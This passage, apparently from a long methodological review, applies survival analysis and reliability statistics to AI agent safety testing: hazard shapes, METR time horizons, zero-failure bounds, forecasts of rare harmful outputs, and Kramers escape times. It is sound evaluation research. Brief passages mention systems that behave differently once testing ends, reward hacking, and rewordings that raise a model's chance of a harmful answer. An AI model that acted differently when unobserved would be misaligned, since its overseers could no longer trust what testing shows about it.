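| Shape k | Time by which 1% of runs have failed | Survival at hour 50 | Survival at hour 200 |
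|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (falling hazard) | 4 minutes | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 2.5 hours | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 16 hours | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The observed survival at hour 50 was 0.80, with an interval wide enough to include all three curves. But the time by which 1% of runs fail differs between the curves by a factor of more than 250. A safety claim usually concerns this early part of the curve, where a small test has recorded no failures, so the claim's validity period can depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

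The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of failures observed than on the number of runs without failures. If the hazard is constant, the relative standard error of its estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, which is 58% for three failures and 10% for a hundred.

### Comparing agents and conditions

Testers often want to know which factors, such as a new tool or a more hostile user, make failures come sooner. A Cox model assumes that each factor multiplies the hazard by its own fixed amount throughout the run. An accelerated-failure-time model assumes instead that each factor multiplies the time to failure by a fixed amount.

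Suppose access to a command line makes the agent in the example riskier. If access doubles the hazard, survival at hour 50 falls from 0.80 to 0.80², or 0.64. If access instead halves the time to failure, survival at hour 50 falls to what it would have been at hour 100 without access, or 0.67. The two answers are close here, but they can differ more when the hazard changes a lot over time.

A Cox model doesn't assume a shape for the baseline hazard. This makes it safe for comparisons, but it can't forecast beyond the observed times without a further assumption. Accelerated-failure-time models usually specify the whole curve, for instance as a Weibull, so they can forecast past those times, but they will be wrong if the true curve has another shape. If a run proceeds in turns or steps, a third option is to predict failure at each step with logistic regression, giving every step its own baseline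 risk.

### Answers abandoned under pressure

Li and colleagues compared several of these models on their eight-turn conversations between hostile users and nine language models, 36,951 turns in total. The users' follow-ups included misleading claims, emotional appeals and appeals to expert opinion. The researchers left out conversations that began with a wrong answer, so a failure always meant that the language model gave up a correct one.

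The clearest risk factor was an abrupt change in meaning from one user message to the next. For GPT-4o, this change had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 in the Cox model and shortened the expected time to failure to about 15% of its length in the accelerated-failure-time model. The total change in meaning over the conversation seemed to lengthen the time to failure, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the model.

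Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to gradual change. Selection could produce the same result, since only long conversations can accumulate a lot of change, and the conversations that last may be those in which the model was surest of its answer. Li and colleagues also describe the conversations with the most accumulated change as their high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

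The accelerated-failure-time models made better forecasts overall, with an average squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. A Cox model requires abrupt changes to multiply the hazard by a constant amount, and a standard check showed that they did not. However, one of the accelerated-failure-time models had an implausibly low error of 0.000 at turn eight, so part of the advantage may come from how the calculation handled conversations that reached the end.

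Li and colleagues also turned the Weibull model into a monitor. At each turn t it estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns, given that the conversation has survived so far:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed. The monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. About 87% of the conversations with an alert therefore went on to fail. If only 1% of conversations failed and both alert rates stayed the same, that share would drop to about 4%.

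### Early spikes and second peaks

Bogdanov and colleagues used the step-by-step kind of model for agents that could claim a small reward at any point or wait for a larger one. Overall, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first opportunity, which is about a third of all claims, and the risk was much lower afterwards. But the pattern differed between the eight models:

- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard throughout.
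- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B had an early spike.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one of them late in the episode.

A five-step test would catch much of the risk in a model with an early spike but miss the second peak in Devstral Small. The fitted curve for an average model would describe neither of them well.

Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65. Requiring an agent to question itself before each choice raised the odds by 10%, even though the question was meant to encourage deliberation.

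These effects varied between models. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of the same task with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. Giving agents the role of a child multiplied their odds of claiming by 66, and requiring them to question themselves raised the odds by 42%. Agents that couldn't see what others were doing had 22% lower odds of claiming, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues found no such effect across the eight models together. The error bars are narrow because there were so many runs, but they cover only the uncertainty for one model on one task, not the differences between models.

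Neither kind of failure is a safety violation. Li and colleagues measured how long a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure. In the waiting task, the rules explicitly allowed the agent to take the small reward at any time, so an agent that took it was impatient but not disobedient. The two lines of work are most useful as examples of method and as evidence that the way the hazard changes over time can differ between models.

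### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Researchers dispute whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord proposed a constant hazard, and so a half-life, based on METR's data on software and research tasks of different lengths. Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data and found k below 1 for every model, which suggests a falling hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for humans.

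Whether k is 1 or 0.6 matters a lot when an agent must be highly reliable. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human an hour, a constant hazard (k = 1) implies that it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. With a falling hazard (k = 0.6), tasks would have to be as short as 3 seconds for the same success rate. On two-hour tasks, the agent would do better with the falling hazard, succeeding 35% of the time compared with 25% under the constant one.

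The data aren't enough to determine the early part of the curve. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a task length for 99% reliability 20 times as long as the Weibull does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and he calls the 99% figures deeply uncertain.

A more basic problem is that METR's curve compares different tasks. Nobody observed one long task and recorded when the agent went wrong. Suppose half of all tasks have a fixed hazard of 0.10 a minute and the other half a fixed hazard of 0.01. The agent never becomes more or less reliable within any task, but the overall figures look like this:

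| Task length (minutes) | Success rate | Hard tasks as a share of successes | Average hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 64% | 29% | 0.036 |
| 30 | 40% | 6% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 28% | 0.5% | 0.010 |

The average hazard falls by more than two thirds in 30 minutes because nearly all the runs still succeeding are on easy tasks. This is another example of frailty, but here the hidden differences are between tasks rather than runs.

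Zhao proves that if a Weibull curve fitted to tasks of different lengths has a k of 0.6, the hazard within each task could have any k of 0.6 or more, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. In one simulation with a constant hazard in every task, the fitted k was 0.532. So a fitted k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't show which.

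There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Each system usually attempted each task several times. If the chance of success depended only on the system and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Some tasks seem to be reliably easy for a given system and others reliably hard, although the share could also be higher if attempts somehow influenced each other's results.

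Nguyen and Fithian also found that task length is a poor predictor of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, difficulty rises much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length. If the curve described a hazard, agents would hardly ever fail between the second minute and the thirtieth. More likely, the 30-minute tasks in this collection happen not to be much harder than the 2-minute ones. If so, the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of an agent's risk of failure over that range.

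### What repeated runs add

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish variation in task difficulty from a changing hazard. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, one attempt at a 30-minute task succeeds 39.5% of the time. If all 30-minute tasks were equally hard, two independent attempts at the same task would both succeed 16% of the time. In the mixture, both succeed 28% of the time, because the successes are concentrated on the easy tasks.

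That 28% is also the success rate for a single attempt at a 60-minute task. The match is no coincidence. With a constant hazard, surviving 30 minutes twice is exactly as hard as surviving 60 minutes once, whatever the hazard of the particular task. Zhao generalises this to

chance that two attempts both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where S is the success curve for single attempts and k is the shape within a task. A tester can therefore ask how much longer a single task must be to match the success rate of a pair.

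| Hazard within a task | k | Length of the matching single task |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 3.2 times as long |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times as long |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times as long |

The method requires attempts at the same task to be independent of each other. If several attempts ran on the same faulty server, they would fail together, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the hazard rises. The method also requires the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length.

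Applying this to METR's data, Zhao found no reliable sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For nine of the ten most capable systems in the newer data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, and excluded those whose times were expert estimates, the evidence was no longer conclusive for any of the ten. Zhao reports that an anonymous paper from the same year, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, also found values of k above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

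### When long tasks have harder openings

Even with repeated runs, these conclusions rely on reading a success curve as a survival curve, which assumes that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If the openings of long tasks are harder, success falls faster with task length, and the hazard appears to rise within tasks even if it doesn't.

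Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic that software could check step by step. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, taking both from lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the extra length. Each experiment used 100 new problems with eight attempts at each length.

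| Experiment | Lengths compared (steps) | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 |
| Second, Qwen3-8B, two sampling settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 |
| Third, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Fourth, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

The assumption failed in all four experiments. In the first, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem went on to step 48.

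The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the loss for Qwen3-8B, though they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b they caused about half of it. The model also wrote longer answers when the lists were longer, so Zhao can't say whether it had trouble finding the right entry or keeping track of a longer calculation. When Qwen3-8B received the second half of a problem as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short problem.

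Success rates for whole tasks would not have revealed any of this. Zhao proves that if the success rate for each problem falls as tasks get longer, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption would produce the same results. To detect a violation of the assumption, a tester has to record whether a run was still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance.

Checkpoints within long runs also allow a direct test of whether the hazard rises. If the average hazard doesn't rise, the chance of completing 48 steps must be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so for at least some problems the second half was riskier than the first. This conclusion doesn't depend on the prefix assumption, because both halves belong to the same runs. It applies to two models on one kind of arithmetic, and it is not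 yet known whether agents on real software tasks behave the same way.

### From task success to safety failures

None of the METR results measure how long an agent keeps to a safety rule. An agent can make a mistake in the first hour, notice it in the second and still complete the task, so a success rate reflects only the errors it never repaired. But deleting the wrong file ends the safe period at once, even if the agent then finishes the task. A tester therefore has to log when each violation happens, not just the final result, and can then estimate the survival curve directly from those times instead of inferring it from tasks of different lengths. The tester also has to replace the minutes a human would need with a measure closer to the agent's opportunities to break the rule.

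Ordinary task failures complicate the estimate because they cut runs short. A model that gives up early has less time to break a rule, so it will look more careful than a persistent one if the tester compares violations per run. Comparing violations per hour avoids this mistake, as long as the runs that end early aren't the ones most likely to have gone wrong later. That condition probably doesn't hold for models that give up at obstacles, as OpenAI's earlier ones did.

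For recoverable violations, a tester can keep a running count instead of plotting a survival curve. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) counts every unsafe response as agents work through a stream of emails. On the same streams, agents with a persistent memory accumulated more violations than an agent without one. This comparison wasn't designed to test whether memory makes an agent more dangerous over time.

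Frailty will matter at least as much for safety as it does for task success. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a framework for predicting violations by agents, reports that violations were more likely in tasks involving communication and data handling than in technical tasks. A curve that pooled the two kinds of task could therefore show a falling hazard even if the hazard did not fall for either kind. Plotting a separate curve for each type of task removes the differences the tester knows about, and running each scenario repeatedly helps to expose the rest.

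Safety testers make a similar prefix assumption when they use short jobs to predict behaviour in long ones, as they often do. A tester could check it by building two versions of a job, one of 100 steps and one of 500, with the same instructions and the same first 100 steps, including a tempting but forbidden deletion at step 50. If agents made the deletion more often in the longer version, for instance because its plan was longer or its file list more crowded, the short job would underestimate the risk even for the steps it covers.

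## Bounding the risk when no failure has been seen

If no run has failed, the tester has no failure times to fit, but the clean runs still limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

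For example, 300 clean runs of 100 turns each put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1% per run. At that rate, an agent deployed for 10,000 similar runs could fail in about 100 of them. For the chance of any failure in those runs to be at most 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million, which takes about three million clean test runs to establish. A reported failure rate of 0% can't be used to calculate an upper limit unless the report also gives the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports no security violations in 20 trials of an unattacked banking agent, but the upper limit was still 16.8% at 97.5% confidence.

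The 300 clean runs ended at turn 100, so they can't be used to estimate the risk at later turns without an assumption about the hazard. If the hazard is constant, 30,000 clean turns limit it to 0.01% a turn, so a run of 1,000 turns has at most about a 9.5% chance of failing. But if the agent loses a rule when its history is first summarised at turn 150, nearly every long run could fail. The tester needs either longer runs or a model of the underlying process to estimate the later risk.

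### Testing until it seems safe to stop

The rule of three applies when the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and none of them fails. In practice, developers often find a failure, fix it and keep testing until they think they have done enough. The main remaining risk is then a kind of failure they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal one. The limit stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it or when testing stops.

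The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a developer who wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1% starts with a score of 1. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the score by 1.01, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1% or more, the score can't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A score of 20 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 1%. If no new kind of failure appears, this takes 302 runs, almost the same as under the rule of three. The full method combines many sizes of bet and many starting points, because the risk of a new kind of failure falls as testing goes on.

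On records of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was tighter than a standard limit that is valid for only one check. But someone has to decide which failures count as the same kind. If the developer treats every unwanted deletion as one kind, the limit will fall quickly, but it won't cover a new way of deleting the wrong file.

### The chance that the next runs are clean

A user may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next m runs will all be clean. A Bayesian calculation answers this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the tester believes about p before testing. With a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n clean runs, averaged over all these values, is

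∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same calculation. Dividing the second by the first gives

chance of m more clean runs after n clean runs = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

| Further runs after 300 clean ones | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 300 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

A clean record therefore gives only an even chance of another clean record of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the same result for running time. Civil aircraft, for example, must often have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving an even chance to another billion. That is about 114,000 years of testing, or 114 years with a thousand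 copies running at once.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires more testing.

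Other evidence, such as a good development process or a mathematical proof, can strengthen the case, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that it isn't enough. If a development method has succeeded in all five earlier projects, the same kind of calculation gives it only a 6/7 chance of succeeding in the next. Someone who requires a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before testing starts that the system meets the requirement.

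Few AI agents have to be as reliable as an aircraft, but they can be used an enormous number of times. If a model answers a billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per query will happen about once a day.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The uniform prior is hard to defend. It implies, for instance, that the system is as likely to fail on more than half of its runs as on fewer than half. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can support. Among the priors that fit those beliefs, they then use the one that gives the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case for the chance of further clean runs.

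Suppose an assessor can defend only one belief, that the system has probability q of being free of faults, in which case it never fails. The assessor says nothing about how often a faulty system would fail. In the worst prior, all the remaining probability falls on a single failure rate x. After k clean runs, the chance of k more is then

(q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^(2k)) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^k)

If x is tiny, the system will probably pass the next k runs too. If x is large, it would probably have failed already. The most damaging value lies in between, and it makes the chance of k more clean runs equal to

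2√q / (1 + √q)

With q = 50%, the chance of passing as many runs again is 83% in the worst case. For 300 runs, the worst case is a failure rate of about 0.29% per run. A system with that rate has a 41% chance of passing the first 300 runs, but will more likely than not fail in the next 300. A q of only 11% is enough to guarantee the even chance that the uniform prior gives.

The result is conservative only relative to the assessor's initial belief. With q = 50% and 300 clean runs, the worst-case chance of 10,000 more clean runs is 54%, compared with 3% under the uniform prior. Almost all of that 54% comes from the initial belief rather than the tests. Such a belief may be reasonable for a short piece of ordinary software that blocks unapproved deletions, but it is much harder to defend for a language model, which gives almost every possible reply some small probability. A single failure also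 lowers the guarantee to zero, because it proves that the system has a fault and the assessor has set no limit on how often a faulty system fails.

More detailed beliefs avoid this collapse, but an assessor who can't justify the exact shape of a prior may still need about ten times as much testing as one who can. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean uses to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be free of failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. Under the worst prior consistent with these probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 clean uses.

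### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A record of passes doesn't show whether a query was almost certain to pass or passed by luck. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment.

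The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. It then plots each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that these points should often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that, for example, one query in 100,000 would exceed.

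A straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the example below, that factor is one half.

| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest query | Chance that this query causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no failure. Yet the trend implies that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about one time in seven when asked. At 10,000 queries a day, such a query would typically arrive within about ten days. Jones and colleagues suggest using such forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

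They tested the method on Claude models, mainly with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test across all sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The deployments they studied were up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

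Measuring the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a query usually means sampling that query thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to need fewer samples. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that the copy gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered copy's. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 ordinary samples from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

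This method matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. For one harmful request, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about how the model will respond to users who word the same request differently.

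The extreme-value forecast can also fail badly on real queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of only 2,050 prompts. The method assumes that the tail stays straight and that the test set contains the riskiest kinds of query. A risky kind that makes up one query in 100,000 will probably be missing from a test of 1,000, and the line then describes only the safer kinds.

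Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risks follow the line. On toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible typically cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. In two artificial settings, their main method cut it by factors of 14 to 60. Because the training changes the model, the developer has to repeat the other safety tests afterwards.

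The extreme-value forecast and importance sampling help a tester extrapolate to more queries, but only for the same system and the same mix of queries. They can't forecast what happens after a model update or when users start asking for different things.

### Runs that are not independent

Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each. If repeated runs of a scenario always have the same result, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. Repeated runs are likely to be somewhat dependent, since breaches in BABA-Bench often recurred when the same model repeated a scenario. A cautious tester can count scenarios instead of runs, and use the remaining budget for new scenarios instead of repeats.

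When test results depend on one another, running more tests may add no information. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider the extreme case in which all tests pass together or fail together. A system with a 10% failure rate would then have a 90% chance of passing all its tests, whether there were ten or a million.

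They also examined an assessor who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, using the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief. As clean tests accumulated, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 first rose and then fell towards zero. If the system can fail, a very long clean record is unlikely when the tests are independent, but unsurprising when they are correlated so that they all pass together. Including this doubt about independence in the calculation shows when more tests of the same kind have stopped helping. The assessor should then check for a shared cause, such as tests that are too easy or a grader that misses failures.

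Attempts in deployment can also depend on each other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each step. The developer wants to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, these 40 results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten.

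Even this limit fails if the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent finds a password that makes both steps of a two-step task succeed, and that otherwise both fail. A developer who tested the steps separately would estimate a 0.01% chance of completing the task with one attempt at each step, but the true chance is 1%. The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore requires each step's chance of success to stay below its tested limit whatever happened earlier. Their test can't check this, but a developer could look for violations by starting some tests with saved progress, old notes or credentials that the agent might have found earlier.

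### Changes in use and behaviour outside tests

A clean record can also become misleading when users start giving the agent different tasks. Suppose only 3 of the 300 test runs (1%) involved financial transfers, but transfers later grow to 20% of real use. Three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% for transfers. The upper limit for the whole deployment therefore rises from 1% to about 13%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

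If the new mix of tasks is known, the tester can run more tests on the tasks that have become common, or give those results more weight. Li and colleagues' method for finding new kinds of failure has an extension for when the mix of test tasks differs from real use. Reweighting can't help with a kind of task that never appeared in the tests, so the developer also has to watch for new kinds of request and test them separately. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but note that a trial release doesn't account for later changes in what users ask.

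The limits also assume that the system behaves the same in tests and in real use. Singh shows that no finite test can bound the later behaviour of a system that acts differently once testing ends, so developers have to keep observing the system during deployment. They can then apply the rule of three to real runs. If a developer reviews 3,000 randomly chosen runs each month and finds no failures, that month's failure rate is at most about 0.1%, provided the reviewers can recognise a failure and the system can't tell which runs they will review.

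## Calculating escape times from a model of the dynamics

A record of runs without failures puts a bound on the risk only for runs of the same kind and length. A tester who has a model of how the system moves between states can calculate the expected time to failure, even if that time is longer than any observed run. The tester can also calculate how it would change if, for example, the agent recovered from trouble less often. SimHack, which forecasts reward hacking by simulating training, is a fitted model of this kind. Robotics, physics and control theory offer older and more general methods.

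### Mean time to failure in a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent can be in one of three states. It is in the safe state while its work goes smoothly, the strained state when it is in trouble but has not broken a rule, and the failed state once it has broken one. At each step, a safe agent becomes strained with probability 0.01. A strained agent recovers with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays strained.

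The average time to failure from each state is one step plus the average time that remains after that step:

m(safe) = 1 + 0.99 m(safe) + 0.01 m(strained)

m(strained) = 1 + 0.5 m(safe) + 0.45 m(strained)

The solution gives an average time to failure, or mean first-passage time, of 1,120 steps from the safe state and 1,020 from the strained one. If the chance of recovery falls to 0.25, the average from the safe state drops to 620 steps, because one strained spell in 6 then ends in failure instead of one in 11. A safe agent still becomes strained as often as before, and a strained agent is no more likely to fail at any given step, so a tester who tracked only those two rates would miss the change.

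The mean escape time, like a half-life, is far too long to use as the time limit for a safety claim. If the claim requires a 99% chance of no failure, this agent meets that requirement for only 13 steps.

A chain can also reduce the number of steps needed for testing. Runs that begin in the safe state produce one failure per 1,120 steps on average. If the tester can put the agent directly into the strained state and stop each test when it recovers or fails, 200 tests would take about 360 steps and produce about 18 failures.

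*Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) applies this method to simple walking robots, which can walk for a very long time on rough ground but will eventually fall. The simplest example is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, rolling down a slope that varies randomly around 8 degrees from step to step. Byl and Tedrake divided the wheel's speed into 250 values, added a failed state for a wheel too slow to complete its next step, and calculated the chance of every transition. When the slope varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the mean time to failure was about 643,600 steps. This mean dropped steeply as the ground became rougher.

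The wheel's starting speed hardly affected this figure, because its influence fell by about half with each step. Most failures came suddenly from ordinary speeds, so a monitor that checked for a slow wheel would have missed them.

Byl and Tedrake warn that such a fine grid of states won't work for more complicated machines. They suggest using reinforcement learning methods to estimate the mean time from experience instead, which might work on a real robot even without a model of its mechanics.

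### Kramers' law

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived a formula for escapes by chance, like that of the ball in the shaken tray:

mean escape time ≈ A · exp(ΔE / T)

ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the strength of the noise, and A depends on the shape of the dip and the rim. The table shows how 10% more noise affects the wait, in units of A.

| ΔE / T | Mean wait | Mean wait with 10% more noise | Reduction |
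|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 94 | 1.6-fold |
| 10 | 22,000 | 8,900 | 2.5-fold |
| 20 | 485 million | 79 million | 6.2-fold |

The longer a state lasts, the more precisely we have to know the barrier and the noise to predict its lifetime. At a barrier-to-noise ratio of 20, a 3.5% error in the ratio doubles or halves the predicted lifetime.

The formula also suggests a way to avoid waiting for rare escapes. A tester can measure escape times under strong noise, plot their logarithms against 1/T, and extend the straight line to weaker noise. The slope of the line is the barrier. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) did this for simulated particles with a barrier of 0.25 and recovered a value of 0.23. Even that small error would make the forecast about five times too short when the barrier is 20 times T. Another limitation is that the formula is exact only in the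 limit of weak noise (*Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, 2026).

### Escape from minima during training

Researchers have applied Kramers' law to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a network on small random batches of examples. The training loss is like a landscape over all possible weights, with valleys where the loss is low. Choosing examples at random adds noise, which can carry the weights out of a valley.

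Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, derived an escape time that grows exponentially with

(B / η) × ΔL

where B is the number of examples in a batch, η is the learning rate and ΔL is the height of the barrier in the loss. The exponent also depends on how sharply the valley curves, and networks leave sharp valleys sooner. Doubling the batch size doubles the exponent, so if the exponent was 10, the wait becomes about 22,000 times as long. Simulations with very small networks, ten units wide, followed the predicted pattern for escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 iterations.

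A network may also get caught elsewhere on its way to the lowest valley. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved upper and lower bounds on the time to reach the lowest point, and both grow exponentially with 1/η. The average time is determined by the trap that is hardest to escape among those the network might fall into, even if that trap lies off the direct route. Forecasting the arrival time therefore requires knowing much more of the landscape than the current valley.

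Even a complete map may not give the right barrier. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trapped a linear network with 170 weights in a poor solution. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with B/η, as Kramers' law predicts. But the slope implied a barrier of 0.15, while the barrier on the lowest path out of the valley was only 0.003, so a forecast based on that path would have had an exponent fifty times too small. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the many other directions in which the network can move.

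Kramers' law assumes noise of constant strength, but Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, showed that for a common type of loss, the noise is proportional to the loss. The escape rate then depends on the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the bottom of the valley, raised to a power. Suppose the loss rises from 0.01 at the bottom to 0.10 at the top in one valley, and from 0.10 to 0.19 in another. Both barriers are 0.09 high, so Kramers' law gives the valleys similar lifetimes. If the power is 10 and everything else is equal, the first lasts about 16 million times as long under Mori and colleagues' formula. Because the power grows with B/η, the predicted wait still grows exponentially with batch size, as it does under Kramers' law.

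The noise may also include occasional very large jumps. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that a network can then jump out of a valley without climbing its side, and that the escape time depends mostly on the valley's width. Xie and colleagues reply that the pattern of large jumps appears when researchers pool the noise from different weights. When Xie's team compared the noise between batches instead, its distribution looked close to a bell curve.

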